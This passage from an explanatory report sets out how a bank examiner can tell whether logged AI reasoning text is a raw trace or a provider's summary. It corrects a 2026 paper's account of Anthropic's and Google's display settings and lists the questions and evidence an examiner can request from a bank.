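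### A published example of the mistake

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September paper on governing AI systems after their release, misdescribes what Anthropic returns. The paper assesses 20 techniques that regulators might use, including monitoring a model's chain of thought. Ansari writes that Anthropic offers three display modes, one of which, "enabled", returns the raw chain of thought, and concludes that Anthropic chose transparency whereas OpenAI chose to expose only summaries.

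Anthropic's documentation contradicts this. No value of the `display` setting returns the raw text. The value `enabled` belongs to a different setting, `type`, where it turns on an older form of reasoning with a fixed token budget. Ansari may have mistaken a value that turns reasoning on for one that makes it readable. Anthropic's newest models reject `enabled`.

Ansari used copies of the documentation from 22 May 2026, while Anthropic's current wording is from November. A later change in Anthropic's wording is unlikely to explain the claim, though, because Anthropic had been returning summaries since it released Claude 4 in May 2025.

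The paper's description of Google has similar problems. Ansari says Google displays full thinking processes in its Agent Studio console but returns only an encrypted signature through its API. However, Google's documentation also calls the console's text summarized, and the API can return a summary too. Ansari seems to have accepted Google's description of the console's text as full, and a bank analyst might do the same.

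These errors don't necessarily undermine the paper's main finding on this technique. Ansari rates it as deployable because providers already expose some form of reasoning, and his definition allows for summaries. A second rater scored it one step lower. Ansari also warns that a trace may not reflect the model's actual computation. But the comparison between companies is wrong, and a regulator who relied on it might believe that banks could obtain full traces simply by choosing Anthropic and changing a setting.

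One researcher's mistake can't show how often examiners would make it. But Ansari works in a university computing department and consulted the providers' documentation to compare what they offer, while an examiner usually has to cover a bank's whole compliance programme and may see only the label on a screen.

### Questions that identify a logged text

An examiner can find out what the restaurant's file contains without understanding how a language model works. She should start with the request that reached the provider and the provider's original response, before the bank's software renamed any fields. If the bank kept neither, she can still ask how the software worked on the day of the decision, but she will have to rely on the bank's account.

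| Question for the bank | Evidence to request | What the answer would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what wrote this text? | The provider's documentation from around the date of the decision | Whether the author was the deciding model, a second model or a person |
| Which model handled the alert? | The model name in the provider's response | Whether the gateway's name for the model is misleading |
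| Which settings reached the provider? | The request after the gateway had processed it | Whether the bank asked for a summary and whether reasoning was on |
| What did the provider call this field? | The original response | Whether several entries are copies of one text, or a status note |
| If the field is blank, did the model reason? | The thinking blocks and token count | Whether the provider withheld the text or the model wrote none |
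| Can anyone still produce the full trace? | The contract and the provider's retention terms | Whether the bank could obtain more if a case required it |
| What does the summarizer tend to leave out? | Test results from the provider or the bank | Whether anyone has measured its omissions |
| Would the bank know if the summarizer changed? | The contract's terms on notice of changes | Whether files from different months are comparable |
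| What did the analyst believe she was reading? | Her screen and training material | Whether she knew that facts might be missing |
| Can the bank justify the decision without this text? | The lookups, the rule applied and any re-runs | Whether the evidence supports the closure |

If the bank's staff can't say whether the text is a summary, an engineer can show the examiner how the `display` setting works. Using a current Claude model, the engineer would send the same invented alert twice, once with `display` set to `summarized` and once with it set to `omitted`. The readable text would normally appear only the first time, but the bank would pay for the reasoning both times. This would show the examiner that the readable text is separate from the reasoning. She could then learn from Anthropic's documentation that a different model writes the text, though not which one.

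The question about the full trace can become harder to answer with time. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, and that Google keeps similar logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. He doesn't specify whether these logs include reasoning traces, and a bank's own contract may have different terms. But if the provider deleted its only copy on such a schedule, an examiner who opened the file a year later could obtain at most the encrypted block, even though US rules require banks to keep many other records for five years.

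The answers may also show that the bank's own staff misunderstood the text. If the analyst's training material describes the summary as "the agent's full reasoning", correcting the label in one file won't be enough. The examiner would want to know how many closures analysts approved on that understanding, and whether anyone had checked a sample of them against the underlying records.

The last question in the table is useful even if the bank can't answer the others. Without the summary, the restaurant's file still shows the six deposits, last year's takings and the branch codes. The examiner can see from the codes that two of the deposits were made at a branch 200 miles away, and can ask the bank who made them.
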